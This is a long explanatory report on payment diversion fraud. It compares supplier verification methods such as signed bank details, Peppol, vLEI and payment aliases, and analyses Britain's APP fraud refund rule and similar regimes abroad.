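Suppose the firm handles 400 changes of bank details a year and each check takes 20 minutes. The 20 minutes is twice the earlier estimate, to allow for unanswered calls, the log and the second approver. The checks would take about 133 hours a year and, at £30 an hour, cost about £4,000, or £10 each.

The calls would cover their cost by preventing one £48,000 loss every twelve years, or one forged request in every 4,800 changes. If they stopped only four forgeries in five, they would break even when one request in 3,840 was forged. If each loss were £23,000, the British business average, the firm would need to prevent one about every six years.

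Calls to confirm bank details would pay for themselves if they saved about one in nine of the large British firms targeted each year from a £48,000 loss. This assumes that the share of large British firms targeted is similar to the 74% of organisations in AFP's survey that faced business email compromise in 2025. Confirmed losses are less frequent. British banks confirmed about 1,200 business cases of invoice and mandate fraud in 2025. Britain has around 45,000 businesses with at least 50 employees, so even if every victim had been that large, each of these businesses would have lost money about once in 37 years on average. But that figure counts only the frauds that got past existing checks, including calls.

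A firm could make fewer calls by having its accounts system block any payment above, say, £500 to an account that nobody has confirmed by phone. The system would then hold the £48,000 until the clerk had spoken to the supplier. Not calling about small suppliers would also save time, but the new details would stay on file, so a criminal could send the request when little was due and wait for a larger invoice.

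## Bank details that the payee can prove

The firm in the example spends about £4,000 a year confirming changes of bank details by phone. It could avoid many of those calls by checking each supplier's identity once and recording something that lets it recognise that supplier's later instructions, such as a cryptographic key, a login or an entry in a payment system's directory.

### Signing the account number

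A digital signature on bank details works like the one mail servers add to emails, except that the supplier hands its public key straight to the firm and keeps the private key secret. Suppose the firm recorded the supplier's public key at a meeting when they first did business. When the supplier really changes banks, this happens:

1. The supplier's software puts its company number, the new sort code and account number, the date and a serial number into one file.
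2. It calculates a fingerprint of the file, a number that changes unpredictably if anyone alters a single digit.
3. It combines the fingerprint with the private key to make a signature, and emails the file and signature to the firm.
4. The firm's software recalculates the fingerprint and uses the stored public key to check that the signature fits.
5. If the signature fits and the serial number is higher than the last one, the software accepts the new details. Otherwise it holds the change and the clerk phones the supplier.

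The serial number stops a criminal from resending an old notice.

In RSA, a widely used signature method, a forger can't produce the signature without the supplier's secret number. The supplier picks two prime numbers, say 5 and 11, and publishes their product, *n* = 55, and a second number, *e* = 3. It then uses the primes and *e* to calculate the secret number, *d* = 27. To sign a fingerprint *h*, the supplier's software calculates *s* = *h*<sup>*d*</sup> mod *n*, where "mod" means the remainder after division. Anyone can check the signature by calculating *s*<sup>*e*</sup> mod *n*, which should equal *h*.

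If the fingerprint is 17, the signature is 8, because 17<sup>27</sup> leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 55. The firm calculates 8<sup>3</sup> = 512, which leaves a remainder of 17, so the signature matches the fingerprint. If a criminal changes the account number and the fingerprint becomes 23, the old signature no longer matches, and making a new one requires the secret 27. Anyone can work out 27 by splitting 55 into 5 and 11, but real keys use a product of more than 600 digits, which nobody knows a practical way to split.

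The forged email on Monday would therefore arrive with no signature or an invalid one. The software doesn't check the email's wording, so better prose wouldn't help the criminal. Hijacking a mailbox wouldn't help either, unless the private key is stored there too.

A signature would also expose a fraud that the reader has almost no way to notice. In Belgian Federal Police's *Falsified invoices*, a cybercrime commissioner in Antwerp describes criminals who log in to mailboxes with leaked passwords. Their software watches for incoming invoices, uses AI to find the account number and payment reference, replaces both and puts the invoice back in the mailbox. The altered invoice looks identical to the original, but either change would alter the fingerprint.

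The firm has to compare the key used to verify a notice with the one it recorded for the supplier, because a criminal can make a key pair in seconds and sign a false notice with it. Software that reports only "valid signature" would approve that notice. The cryptographic signature on an email has the same weakness when the criminal owns the sending domain. A correct signature also can't reveal that a supplier's employee typed a wrong digit before signing, though a name check or a test payment can.

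### One enrolment for many customers

Suppose the firm's 400 changes a year come from 2,000 suppliers, each of which changes banks about once in five years. Recording a key for every supplier would take 2,000 checks and cost £20,000 at the earlier price of £10 each. Even if every supplier signed every change, the firm would save only £4,000 a year and need five years to recover that cost. A firm acting alone therefore has little reason to start.

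The sums improve if one enrolment serves all of a supplier's customers, though then a single false enrolment can deceive all of them too. The main systems divide the work differently:

| System | Who vouches for the payee's identity | Who checks that the account is the payee's | Users in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier portal | The paying firm or the portal's operator | The same, if anyone | No overall count |
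| Peppol e-invoices | The supplier's service provider | Nobody in the network | 995,819 businesses in Belgium |
| Verifiable LEI | An issuer approved by the foundation GLEIF | Nobody | Some of the 3.1 million holders of an ordinary LEI |
| European Business Wallet | A provider authorised by public authorities | Not settled | None, as it is still a proposal |
| UPI (India) and Pix (Brazil) | The payee's bank | The payee's bank | Tens of millions of Indian merchants, over ten million Brazilian businesses |

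Only a bank knows for certain who holds an account with it, and banks confirm the account holder only in the system in the last row. With the other systems, the firm can learn at most that the account number came from the real supplier. That is enough to stop payment diversion, since the real supplier has no reason to give a criminal's account number.

### Supplier portals

Many large companies make suppliers enter their own bank details on a website. If a company accepts changes only there, its clerks can ignore emails asking for changes, and a criminal has to get into the supplier's account on the website instead.

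The security of the login then matters a great deal, because criminals can relay a password and a one-time code through a fake page, as they did in the August 2026 campaign against Microsoft accounts. A passkey resists this because the user's phone or computer holds a private key and will sign in only to the website's real address.

If the firm invites suppliers to its portal by emailing them a link, a criminal who controls a supplier's mailbox can use the link to register as that supplier. A supplier with fifty large customers may also have fifty logins, each with its own reset procedure, and is likely to handle them carelessly.

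### E-invoicing networks

Peppol is a network through which businesses send each other invoices as structured data that accounting software can read. Each business joins through a service provider. The supplier's provider sends the invoice to the customer's provider, and the two identify themselves to each other with cryptographic certificates. The customer's provider can therefore be sure which provider sent the invoice, but it relies on that provider to identify the supplier.

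Belgium made structured e-invoices compulsory between its businesses in January 2026, with a three-month tolerance period that ended on 31 March, according to EY's *How Belgium’s 2026 e-invoicing mandate will reshape your business*. In April 2025, about 250,000 of the country's nearly 1.2 million VAT-registered businesses were on Peppol, according to *Facturen op papier en via pdf binnenkort verleden tijd!* (2025) from the finance ministry, FOD Financiën. By March 2026, 995,819 were, or 83%, according to the ministry's *Peppol bereikt 83% gebruikers, goed voor 153.000 extra ondernemingen* (2026). The ministry expects the share to reach at most about 90%, because some registered businesses never invoice another business. Australia has passed five million Peppol invoices, according to the Australian Taxation Office's *Minutes* (2026) of its forum for service providers.

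The EU will require e-invoices for trade between businesses in different member states from 1 July 2030, and until then a foreign supplier can still email a PDF. Andersen's *Peppol countdown* explains that Belgium's rule also leaves out companies registered for Belgian VAT but not established in Belgium.

The protection depends on how carefully providers enrol businesses. *Internal Regulations Part II* (2023), from OpenPeppol, the association that runs the network, requires a provider to know each user's legal number, name, address and contact details. The provider must also have "proof of ownership", meaning that the information came from the business itself. It must verify all this if it can do so with reasonable effort. These required details don't include a bank account. A supplier can put any account number on an invoice, and so can a criminal who has joined in the supplier's name. OpenPeppol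 issued a new version of its regulations in June 2026.

*End User Identification* (2022), A-NZ Peppol's detailed guidance for Australia and New Zealand on the predecessor of the 2023 rules, shows how little a provider may have to check. The applicant's number and name must match the public business register, but a criminal can copy both from there. The guidance only recommends establishing that the applicant belongs to the business. One method it suggests is to communicate through the business's email address, which a criminal who had hijacked the mailbox could also do.

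In Belgium, the government's platform created many Peppol identities automatically, so some businesses had one without knowing it. VATupdate's *Risk of identity fraud with mandatory e-invoicing via Peppol* (2026) describes how two Belgian security companies, SalesBridge and SafeByte, showed that fraudulent invoices could travel through the network and look legitimate. A fraudster could claim an unused identity before its owner did, or register another company's name and VAT number with a careless provider. The demonstration does not show how often this happens.

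Criminals have used e-invoicing networks. Finland's Peppol authority, the State Treasury, warned in *Fraudulent invoices targeting companies in the Peppol network* that it had found English-language offers disguised as invoices, some of them sent to Finnish companies. Those senders were trying to get paid for something the recipient never ordered, which isn't payment diversion. Maventa's *Security alert* (2025) describes a more worrying case, in which an intruder got into another e-invoicing operator's system and sent fraudulent invoices, which accounting software fetched automatically and passed on to customers.

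The networks have an advantage over email because a provider can cut off a sender. The breached operator disabled the affected company's invoicing on the day it learned of the fraud, and Maventa's *Possible fraudulent invoices in Peppol network* reports that the sender in the Finnish case had been blocked. A criminal who loses an email address can open another in minutes, but needs another provider to accept a false enrolment to get a new Peppol identity.

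Providers should become more careful because, from July 2027, they will have to hold a security certificate that covers how they identify their users, according to the timetable from Italy's digital agency, AgID (2026). In the meantime, firms can buy the missing account check separately. The Belgian company Isabel Group (2026) sells a service that compares the account number on an e-invoice with the company's name and looks for signs of a hijacked Peppol address.

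### Company credentials and business wallets

A company credential could work with any customer, even by email, whereas an invoice network only helps customers who are on it. The legal entity identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that identifies a company or other organisation in a global database. The verifiable LEI (vLEI) lets a company prove cryptographically that the code is its own.

The proof is a chain of signatures. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) approves issuers. According to GLEIF's *Get a vLEI*, an issuer checks a company and signs a credential for it, and can then sign credentials for people in official roles, such as a finance director. If the finance director signs the supplier's new bank details with such a credential, the firm's software can follow the signatures back to GLEIF and compare the LEI in the credential with the one in the supplier's file.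 This works even if the software has never dealt with that director before, so it suits companies whose staff change often.

The firm is then trusting the issuer. Under GLEIF's *vLEI Issuer Qualification Program Manual* (2026), any organisation except a sole trader can apply to become an issuer, but it must pass GLEIF's qualification programme.

Few suppliers could use this today. GLEIF's *The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) in Q2 2026* (2026) reports just over 3.1 million active LEIs worldwide in June 2026, fewer than the number of companies on the British register. Only some holders also have a vLEI. The renewal rate was 57%, and an unrenewed LEI may list an out-of-date address or owner.

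The European Business Wallet would give companies a similar tool backed by law. The European Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, building on the EU's existing digital identity framework, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Companies could prove who they are, check who others are, and sign, timestamp and seal documents. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 9 June 2026, before the European Parliament had agreed its own, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts general approach on European Business Wallet, with national flexibilities*. EU leaders want a final deal before the end of 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes for digital wallets to streamline cross-border business verification*.

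Public bodies would have to accept the wallet for certain purposes within 24 months of the law taking effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes feedback period on regulation*. That requirement would not cover firms paying suppliers, so the wallet will stop invoice fraud only if accounting software makes it easy to check a sealed invoice. The wallet can also carry documents issued by others, so a bank could certify that an account belongs to the company, which would fill the gap in the table.

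### Paying a registered alias

India and Brazil let payers use an alias the payee's bank has linked to an account. In India's UPI, the payer enters an address that looks like an email address, or scans a code, and the app shows the payee's name before the payment. Since mid-2025, apps have had to show the name in the bank's records, not a nickname the user chose. In Brazil's Pix, which the central bank runs, the alias can be a phone number, an email address, a random string or the payee's tax number. The payer sees the registered name and part of the tax number.

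A tax number is an especially good alias for paying suppliers, because a bank will link it only to an account held by the company with that number. If the supplier changes banks, it moves the alias to its new account, and its customers don't have to change anything. An honest supplier then has no reason to send new bank details, so an email asking for a change is suspicious in itself.

But the payer can still choose a different alias. If the email asks the clerk to scan a code "for this invoice only", the app will show the name on a mule account, and the clerk has to notice that it is wrong, as with a name check. There is still a good deal of fraud on both systems in which victims send money to accounts held by fraudsters or mules. UPI also limits ordinary payments to 100,000 rupees, under £1,000, so it could not be used for the £48,000 payment. Britain had a service for paying a mobile number,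 Paym, but closed it in 2023.

### Suppliers who have not joined

A criminal who can't forge a signature can send an unsigned request and hope that the firm accepts it. Most firms must still accept unsigned requests, because most of their suppliers can't sign. In the earlier example, companies receive 10,000 requests to change bank details, 100 of them forged. Suppose that no criminal can sign and that the companies flag every unsigned request as a possible forgery.

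| Honest suppliers that sign | False alarms | Forgeries flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,950 | 100 | 2% |
| 83%, as on Peppol in Belgium | 1,683 | 100 | 6% |
| 99% | 99 | 100 | 50% |

The rule flags every forgery from the start, but until nearly everyone has joined, a missing signature is only weak evidence that a request is forged, so the firm still has to phone the supplier.

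A firm doesn't have to wait for every supplier to join. It can record which suppliers sign their requests and refuse unsigned changes from them. A missing signature from a supplier that has signed for three years is a much better warning than the 6% in the table. Criminals will then impersonate a supplier that has not joined, or make up a reason for the missing signature.

### Lost keys and false enrolment

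Honest suppliers lose keys, replace phones and forget passwords, so every system needs a way to recover. If the paying firm accepts a new key by email, anyone who controls the supplier's mailbox can replace the old key, and the signatures add no protection. A help desk that resets a portal login for a caller who sounds like the supplier's finance manager is also vulnerable, because software can clone that voice.

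A supplier that still has its old key can use it to sign the new one, and the firm doesn't need to phone to check. If the old key is gone, the firm should treat the request to replace it like a change of bank details, by phoning the contact on file and waiting a few days before paying anything to a new account. The firm should also tell the supplier's other contacts about the key change, so that the real supplier can object.

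A stolen key is worse than a lost one, because the thief can sign a false account number and the firm will accept it without phoning, since the signature was meant to replace the call. The supplier can cancel the key once it notices the theft, but this helps only if the firm checks for cancelled keys before each payment. The key is harder to steal if the supplier keeps it on a separate device from the computer it uses for email. For a payment as large as £48,000, a firm might reasonably ask for both a signature and a call.

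A criminal can also register a real company whose name resembles a supplier's. To impersonate Designcraft, they could set up Designcroft Ltd and obtain a real company number, a Peppol identity and an LEI for it. Every signature it makes will be valid, and every check will correctly show that Designcroft sent the invoice. The fraud fails only if the paying firm's software compares the identifier with the one on file for Designcraft. People tend to compare names, and a green tick beside a nearly correct name could persuade them more than an unsigned email would.

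### Whether fraud has fallen

No published study seems to have measured how much any of these systems reduces payment diversion. The argument for signatures is based on how they work, and it is strong in the case of Monday's forged email. It is not known how often criminals would get round signatures through false enrolment, resets and unsigned requests.

Belgium may provide the first good evidence of whether Peppol reduces invoice fraud, because its businesses moved to the network quickly while invoices to consumers stayed outside the mandate. If the network helps, fraud on invoices between businesses should fall relative to fraud on invoices to consumers. The Antwerp police warned in 2026 that invoice fraud was rising, but the warning covers both groups and concerns emailed invoices, so it doesn't show whether Peppol helps. A fall in emailed fraud alone wouldn't show this either, since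 some criminals may move to Peppol.

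## Rules that make banks refund victims

Most suppliers can't yet prove their bank details, and clerks sometimes skip the phone call to check them, so some forged requests will succeed. Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers who lose money this way, which is called authorised push payment (APP) fraud.

This reimbursement requirement replaced a voluntary code that many large banks had signed. In 2023 the banks that had signed refunded 68% of the money their customers lost, compared with 17% for the other banks, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee.

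### Who can claim

The rule protects individuals, microenterprises and charities, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025). Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) defines a microenterprise as one that employs fewer than ten people and has a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. It defines a qualifying charity as one with an income below £1 million a year.

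To qualify for a refund, the victim must have paid through Faster Payments or CHAPS, from one British account to another that the victim doesn't control. The money must also have gone to someone the victim didn't mean to pay, as with a forged invoice, or been used for a purpose the victim didn't intend, as with a fake investment.

These conditions exclude transfers abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and transfers between a person's own accounts, unless a criminal controls the receiving account. They also exclude payments through Bacs, a slower British system that many companies use to pay suppliers. Disputes with a genuine seller over missing or faulty goods don't count as fraud. Banks don't have to refund more than £85,000 per claim, or consider claims made more than 13 months after the last payment.

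Small changes to the £48,000 example therefore make a large difference:

| Who paid, and how | Refund the rule guarantees |
|---|---|
| Eight staff, £1 million turnover, by Faster Payments | £47,900 or £48,000 |
| The same firm, by Bacs | Nothing |
| The same firm, to an account in Spain | Nothing |
| The same firm, with a £120,000 invoice paid by CHAPS | At most £85,000 |
| Fifty staff, by Faster Payments | Nothing |

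A firm with nine employees could lose its protection by hiring a tenth. Any bank may refund more than the rule requires, but it pays all of the extra itself.

### From the claim to the refund

Suppose the eight-person firm learns of the fraud on a Monday, when its supplier rings about the overdue invoice, and phones its bank that morning. Under Pay.UK's *FPS Reimbursement Rules* (2026), the claim goes like this:

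1. The firm's bank tells the receiving bank within two business hours, giving the account numbers and the amount.
2. The receiving bank has until the end of Thursday to send any relevant information.
3. The firm's bank decides whether the claim qualifies, and refunds the firm by the following Monday, five business days after the report. It can pause the clock while it waits for information, but must decide before the end of the 35th business day.
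4. The firm's bank asks the receiving bank for its half, which is due within another five business days.

The firm's bank may deduct an excess of up to £100 from the refund. If it deducts the full £100, the firm gets £47,900 and each bank pays £23,950. If it waives the excess, the firm gets the full £48,000, but the receiving bank still pays only £23,950, so the firm's bank pays £24,050.

A customer who disagrees with the bank's decision can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between financial firms and their customers. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that banks closed 82% of claims within five business days during the first 18 months. That figure includes rejected claims.

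### What the customer has to do

A bank can refuse a refund if the customer took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent. To judge negligence, the regulator set a "consumer standard of caution" with four duties:

1. Take account of a specific warning from the bank or the police.
2. Report the fraud promptly after learning of it or suspecting it.
3. Answer the bank's reasonable requests for information.
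4. Let the bank tell the police, or report the fraud to them directly if the bank asks.

The Payment Systems Regulator's *The Consumer Standard of Caution Exception Guidance* (2023) states that banks can't add to customers' duties through their terms and conditions. None of the four existing duties requires the customer to recognise a forged email or a cloned voice, so the strength of a victim's claim doesn't depend on how good the forgery is.

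Only the first duty can apply before the money has gone. The warning must be specific to the customer and the payment, and must make clear how likely the payment is to be a scam. General warnings shown with most payments don't count. A customer who goes ahead after a specific warning isn't automatically grossly negligent. The bank must consider how certain the warning was and how elaborate the deception, and must prove that the customer showed a "significant degree of carelessness".

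The guidance doesn't mention name checks. A "no match" result concerns one payment, but the customer can't tell from it how likely fraud is, and most people who see one are making an honest payment. A bank relying on that result alone would probably have a weak case. Its case would be much stronger if an employee had phoned the clerk to say that the account belonged to a stranger and the request looked like invoice fraud.

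Banks can't use the exception, or keep the excess, when a customer's vulnerability materially affected their ability to resist the scam, a test set out in the Payment Systems Regulator's *The Consumer Standard of Caution Exception* (2023).

UK Finance (2022), which represents the banks, argued that gross negligence was too high a bar for refusing a refund, and proposed reducing the refund in proportion to the customer's negligence. If an adjudicator had found the clerk 30% to blame, the firm would have got back £33,600. The consumer group Which? wanted a lapse to count against the victim only if the bank had met its own obligations and could show that the lapse contributed significantly to the fraud.

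Under UK Finance's proposal, a refund would have depended partly on how convincing the forgery was, because the bank would have had to ask whether a careful person would have noticed it. In theory, better forgeries would help victims under this test, since even careful people would miss them. But the bank and the victim would have to argue about how convincing an email or phone call had been, and a victim of voice cloning may have no recording to show.

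### Placing the loss on whoever can prevent it

Many lawyers and economists argue that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, developed the idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). People who bear a loss have a reason to prevent it, so making the party who can do so most cheaply bear it should reduce the combined cost of accidents and precautions.

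A precaution that costs *c* and prevents losses of *B* is worth taking if *c* is less than *B*. But someone who bears only a share *s* of the losses saves only *sB*, so they will take the precaution only if *c* is less than *sB*.

For example, suppose software costing £400,000 a year would let a receiving bank block £1 million of fraud a year. Before October 2024, receiving banks generally refunded nothing, so the software would have saved the bank no money. Now the bank pays half of each refund, so the software would save it £500,000 and be worth buying. But if the software cost £700,000, the bank wouldn't buy it, even though it would prevent more loss than it cost. Splitting the refund gives both banks a reason to act, but a weaker one than a bank would have if it paid the whole refund.

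The regulator made receiving banks pay because they provide the accounts that criminals use. A receiving bank may see £48,000 arrive in a new account and nearly all of it leave within the hour. It can notice this however convincing the scam email was, and closing one mule account may protect several victims.

The payer may be able to prevent payment diversion most cheaply, since a call to the supplier costs about £10 and usually stops the fraud. A firm that handles hundreds of changes of bank details a year can make these calls routine, but someone buying a house may never have dealt with such a change before. This is a reasonable argument for refunding individuals and very small firms but not large ones. The scope of the regulator's rules instead largely follows the existing rules on who can complain to the ombudsman.

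Better forgeries make careful reading less effective at preventing fraud. This strengthens the case for making banks refund customers who had no other defence, but it doesn't much change the case for refunding a firm that could have phoned the payee to check.

A customer who expects a refund also has less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. The £100 excess is meant to reduce this, but it is only 0.2% of a £48,000 payment. The payer's other reasons for caution, such as avoiding the distress of a fraud and an angry supplier, probably matter more at that size.

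### Whether fraud fell

The July 2026 evaluation by Frontier Economics compares April to December 2023 with the first year after the rule took effect. It treats the nine months in between as a transition period, because banks may already have been preparing for the rule.

The regulator required 23 firms to supply data. Frontier could use figures from 19 of them to measure losses, and those 19 handle about 95% of Faster Payments. Some victims take months to realise what has happened, so Frontier counted only frauds reported within six months of the payment. These accounted for 80% of the money lost in the earlier period. Frontier also adjusted for the peak in losses every summer.

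On this measure, monthly losses were 21% lower after the rule took effect, a reduction equivalent to £73 million a year. Losses per £1 million sent fell from £181 to £116. The number of fraudulent payments fell less, from about 39,600 a month to 34,700. It rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly in low-value scams.

Every bank came under the rule on the same day, so Frontier had no control group. Instead, it checked whether fraud fell most at the firms with the most to lose:

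| Type of fraud | Change at the five firms with the highest earlier rates | Change at the five firms with the lowest earlier rates |
|---|---|---|
| Received by the firm's accounts | Fell by 52% to 94% | Fell by up to 23%, or did not fall |
| Sent by the firm's customers | Fell by 43% to 88% | From a 36% fall to a 64% rise |

Interviews support this explanation. One firm that hadn't signed the old code said the rule led its chief executive to review its fraud controls and was "the main driver behind the investment". The firm then added new detection models and held risky payments for review, and its losses were about half what it had forecast.

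The comparison between firms is weaker than it looks. A firm with an unusually high fraud rate in one period will often have a lower one in the next, even if nothing else changes. Many of the worst performers had basic controls that they might have improved anyway. Name checks were also spreading to smaller firms over the same period, so some of the firms with the strongest new reason to fight fraud also got a new way to do it. Frontier replies that the largest banks, which handle about 90% of these payments, already offered name checks. That limits how much the spread of name checks could have affected the national total, but not how much it could have affected the smaller firms that improved most.

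Frontier concludes that the rule caused at least part of the fall but can't say exactly how much. In its response, the Payment Systems Regulator described the whole £73 million as "due to the policy".

The evidence for payment diversion is less encouraging. In 2025, the rule's first full year, invoice and mandate losses rose on personal accounts but fell by 13% on business accounts, where most of the money probably belongs to firms too large to claim. If refunds were the main influence, one would expect personal accounts to have done better than business accounts. The personal total is small, so a few stolen house deposits could have caused the rise. Late reporting is an unlikely explanation, since unpaid suppliers soon complain.

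### Costs and benefits

Frontier estimates that the rule and related reporting cost banks £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly for detecting and preventing fraud. It scaled up answers from 17 firms to cover the whole market, and the firms found it hard to separate these costs from what they would have spent anyway.

| Annual effect | £ million |
|---|---|
| Fall in fraud | +73 |
| Banks' added costs | −44 to −56 |
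| **Net benefit** | **+17 to +29** |
| Likely fall in frauds that victims had not yet reported | +18 |
| Rise in fraud sent to foreign accounts | −39 |
| **Net benefit after both adjustments** | **−4 to +8** |

Refunds don't appear in the table because they move money from banks to customers without changing the total. Victims gained about £39 million a year because banks refunded a larger share of losses. Fraud also fell by £73 million, which saved victims another £34 million that banks would not have refunded at the old rate. Together, the two gains match the fall in fraud because banks' total refund bill barely changed, as they were refunding a larger share of a smaller amount.

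Both adjustments are guesses. The first assumes that frauds victims report late, such as fake investments, fell as much as the rest. The second attributes the entire rise in fraudulent payments sent abroad to the rule, which probably exaggerates its harm. Frontier still expects a positive result, because it thinks fraud would otherwise have grown as criminals used AI and people made more payments online. That is plausible for fake investments but less certain for forged invoices, since British losses from those were falling before the rule began.

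### Why the official figures disagree

Frontier reports that banks refunded 54% of APP losses before the rule and 65% afterwards. The regulator's figure is 88%. Both can be right because Frontier and the regulator divide the refunds by different totals.

Frontier calculated refunds as a share of nearly all confirmed APP fraud over Faster Payments, including many cases the rule excludes, such as payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. The regulator counted only claims that banks had accepted as eligible. If £74 of every £100 lost is eligible, refunding 88% of that returns £65. The two rates together imply that about a quarter of losses fall outside the rule or fail its tests, although the figures cover slightly different periods.

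The regulator's rate is below 100% partly because its total includes money above the £85,000 cap and amounts within the excess. The regulator's response to the evaluation also gives a rate of 97% for claims within the rule, but doesn't explain the calculation. The 65% is the better guide to a victim's chance of getting money back, while the 88% reflects how fully banks refund the people they accept as eligible.

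The share of losses refunded ranges from 21% to 94% across banks, although some of that difference comes from how each bank records its data. One bank refused more than a quarter of claims because the customer had been careless, while others refused none for that reason. The average refusal rate for carelessness was about 3%.

UK Finance reported a 19% rise in APP losses for 2025. It counts a fraud when the bank closes the case, whereas Frontier counts it when the victim pays. Refundee, a company that handles victims' claims, found that victims of investment fraud took 18 months on average to report it, which means many of the cases closed in 2025 began before the rule took effect. When Frontier grouped its own data by claim date and left out investment fraud, the two sources broadly agreed.

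UK Finance's total rose by another 22% in the first half of 2026. With an 18-month delay, investment cases reported then would date, on average, from the second half of 2024, around the time the rule began. If losses keep rising through 2027, old cases won't explain the increase, and the fall that Frontier measured may not have included the most expensive kind of fraud.

### Fraud that moved elsewhere

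Criminals can avoid the rule by asking for payments it doesn't cover. Frontier estimates that personal account losses from APP fraud involving payments abroad were stable for several years, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million. The second rise began in 2023, before the regulator had settled the final rules, so growing use of cryptocurrency probably explains some of it.

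Most of the people Frontier interviewed believed that criminals were changing tactics because of the rule. Some banks said their work on APP fraud had also helped against other frauds, and others said it had taken staff away from fighting those frauds.

Neither the refund rule nor the name check would cover an eight-person firm's payment to a foreign account, so the firm has more reason to phone a supplier about a request for such a payment than about any other request.

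### Whether customers became careless

Before the rule began, many firms warned that it would make customers careless (Payment Systems Regulator, *Fighting authorised push payment fraud*, 2023). Frontier has found no sign of this so far. Banks rejected about 3% of claims by value for lack of caution, and 0.5% because the customer was part of the fraud.

These figures can't settle whether the refund rule makes customers less careful. Several banks told Frontier that the caution test was hard to apply even when they thought a customer had been careless, and a few suspected more false claims than they could prove. The rule may also not have changed customers' behaviour yet, because only 24% of people in a January 2025 survey knew it existed. Its effect will be easier to judge if awareness spreads.

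In FF News' *The Payments Association Calls on the Newly Appointed Economic Secretary*, a trade body representing smaller payment companies asked the government to cap refunds at £30,000, warning that the rule could push them out of Britain. Under that cap, the eight-person firm would have lost at least £18,000. Frontier found no clear evidence that companies had left. For most firms, refund costs either fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, but for one they rose by 2.6%. Frontier considers the longer-term effects on competition uncertain.

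### Platforms and phone companies

Banks object that they pay for frauds that begin elsewhere. UK Finance points out that 66% of APP fraud starts online and 17% through phone networks, yet banks are the only businesses that must refund victims. It wants technology and telecoms companies to contribute financially and to face stronger duties to stop fraud.

The 66% is probably a share of cases, many of them small purchase scams. In figures from the regulator that Frontier cites, online platforms account for 69% of cases but only 30% of the money lost, while telecoms account for 12% of cases and 31% of the money.

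The banks' objection is strong because a social media company that can cheaply remove an advert for a fake investment has little financial reason to do so if a bank refunds the victims. This supports making platforms pay as well. It doesn't show that banks should pay less, because the criminal still needs a bank account and the platform can't see the payment. The regulator's managing director, David Geale, has also called for a "step-change" from technology and telecoms companies.

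Making platforms pay would do little about the £48,000 fraud, which began with an email from a forged or hijacked address. A criminal can send a forged invoice without using a social network or an online marketplace. A phone company might share the blame if the criminal faked the supplier's caller ID.

The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation for December 2026 and a decision for May 2027. The regulator intends to consider clearer guidance on the standard of caution and on payments between a person's own accounts, as well as yearly data on the platforms that criminals use, but it does not propose making those platforms pay.

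### Rules in the EU, Singapore and Australia

Other governments have been more willing to involve platforms and phone companies, but have given victims a narrower right to a refund.

EU negotiators reached a provisional deal on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025, but its rules don't apply yet. A bank will have to refund a consumer deceived by a criminal posing as that bank, provided the consumer reports the fraud to the bank and the police. A bank that lacks the required fraud controls will also be liable for the resulting losses. Banks that refund customers will be able to recover money from an online platform that knew about fraudulent content and left it up. Britain is revising its payments law separately, and the law firm Simmons & Simmons (2026) says the Treasury's proposals take "quite a different approach".

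The refund for impersonation wouldn't help the firm in the £48,000 case, because the criminal posed as a supplier and the firm isn't a consumer. The firm could try to show that its bank's controls were inadequate. Under a separate EU rule, a bank must also pay if it fails to carry out a required name check.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, sets duties for banks and phone companies. For example, a bank must delay risky account activity for 12 hours after someone sets up a new digital security token, and a phone company must block texts from unauthorised senders. If the bank failed in its duties, it bears the loss. If the bank met its duties but the phone company didn't, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer gets nothing under the framework.

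The framework covers phishing in which criminals trick customers into giving up their login details and then make the payment themselves. The firm in the £48,000 case ordered its own payment, so the framework would not cover its loss.

Australia passed its Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. It lets the government require banks, phone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams, with fines that can exceed A$50 million. The duties take effect as the government designates each sector and writes detailed codes. Victims can seek compensation under the framework only if a regulated company broke its duties. They include many small businesses too large to count as microenterprises in Britain, so a fifty-person firm might have a claim in Australia.

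| Rule | Who may have to pay | What decides the refund | Could the £48,000 firm claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Both banks, half each | Whether the victim and payment qualify | Yes, with fewer than ten staff and a small enough turnover or balance sheet |
| EU, agreed but not yet applied | The victim's bank, which may recover from a platform | Whether the criminal posed as the bank, or the bank lacked controls | Only if the bank's controls fell short |
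| Singapore | The bank, or else the phone company | Whether either failed a listed duty in a phishing case | No |
| Australia | Any regulated company at fault | Whether a company broke its duties | Perhaps, if it counts as a small business |

No rule in the table makes the refund depend on whether the victim should have spotted a forgery. But in Singapore and Australia, the victim's claim depends on what happened inside a bank or phone company, which the victim can't see. The defrauded firm would know its money was gone, but it would need the bank's records, or an ombudsman with access to them, to learn whether the bank had missed a warning.

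Duties also affect how companies fight fraud. With a list of duties, a bank knows what to spend money on, and if it has done everything on the list, it doesn't pay for frauds it couldn't have stopped. But it then gains little financially from doing more, even if criminals have found a way round the list. Under the British rule, a bank saves money by stopping any eligible fraud, including kinds that no regulator has thought of yet. It will sometimes pay, though, for a fraud that only the customer could have prevented.

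## Who bears the loss when a company is deceived

If the firm in the £48,000 case has fifty employees, it falls outside the British refund rule. American law on electronic transfers protects consumers rather than companies, and mainly against payments they never authorised. Most BEC victims are organisations, so they depend on older rules. The firm can try to recover the money from a bank, refuse to pay the supplier a second time, or claim on its insurance.

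### The firm's own bank

In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has enacted, governs transfers between businesses. When a customer disputes a payment, it works like this:

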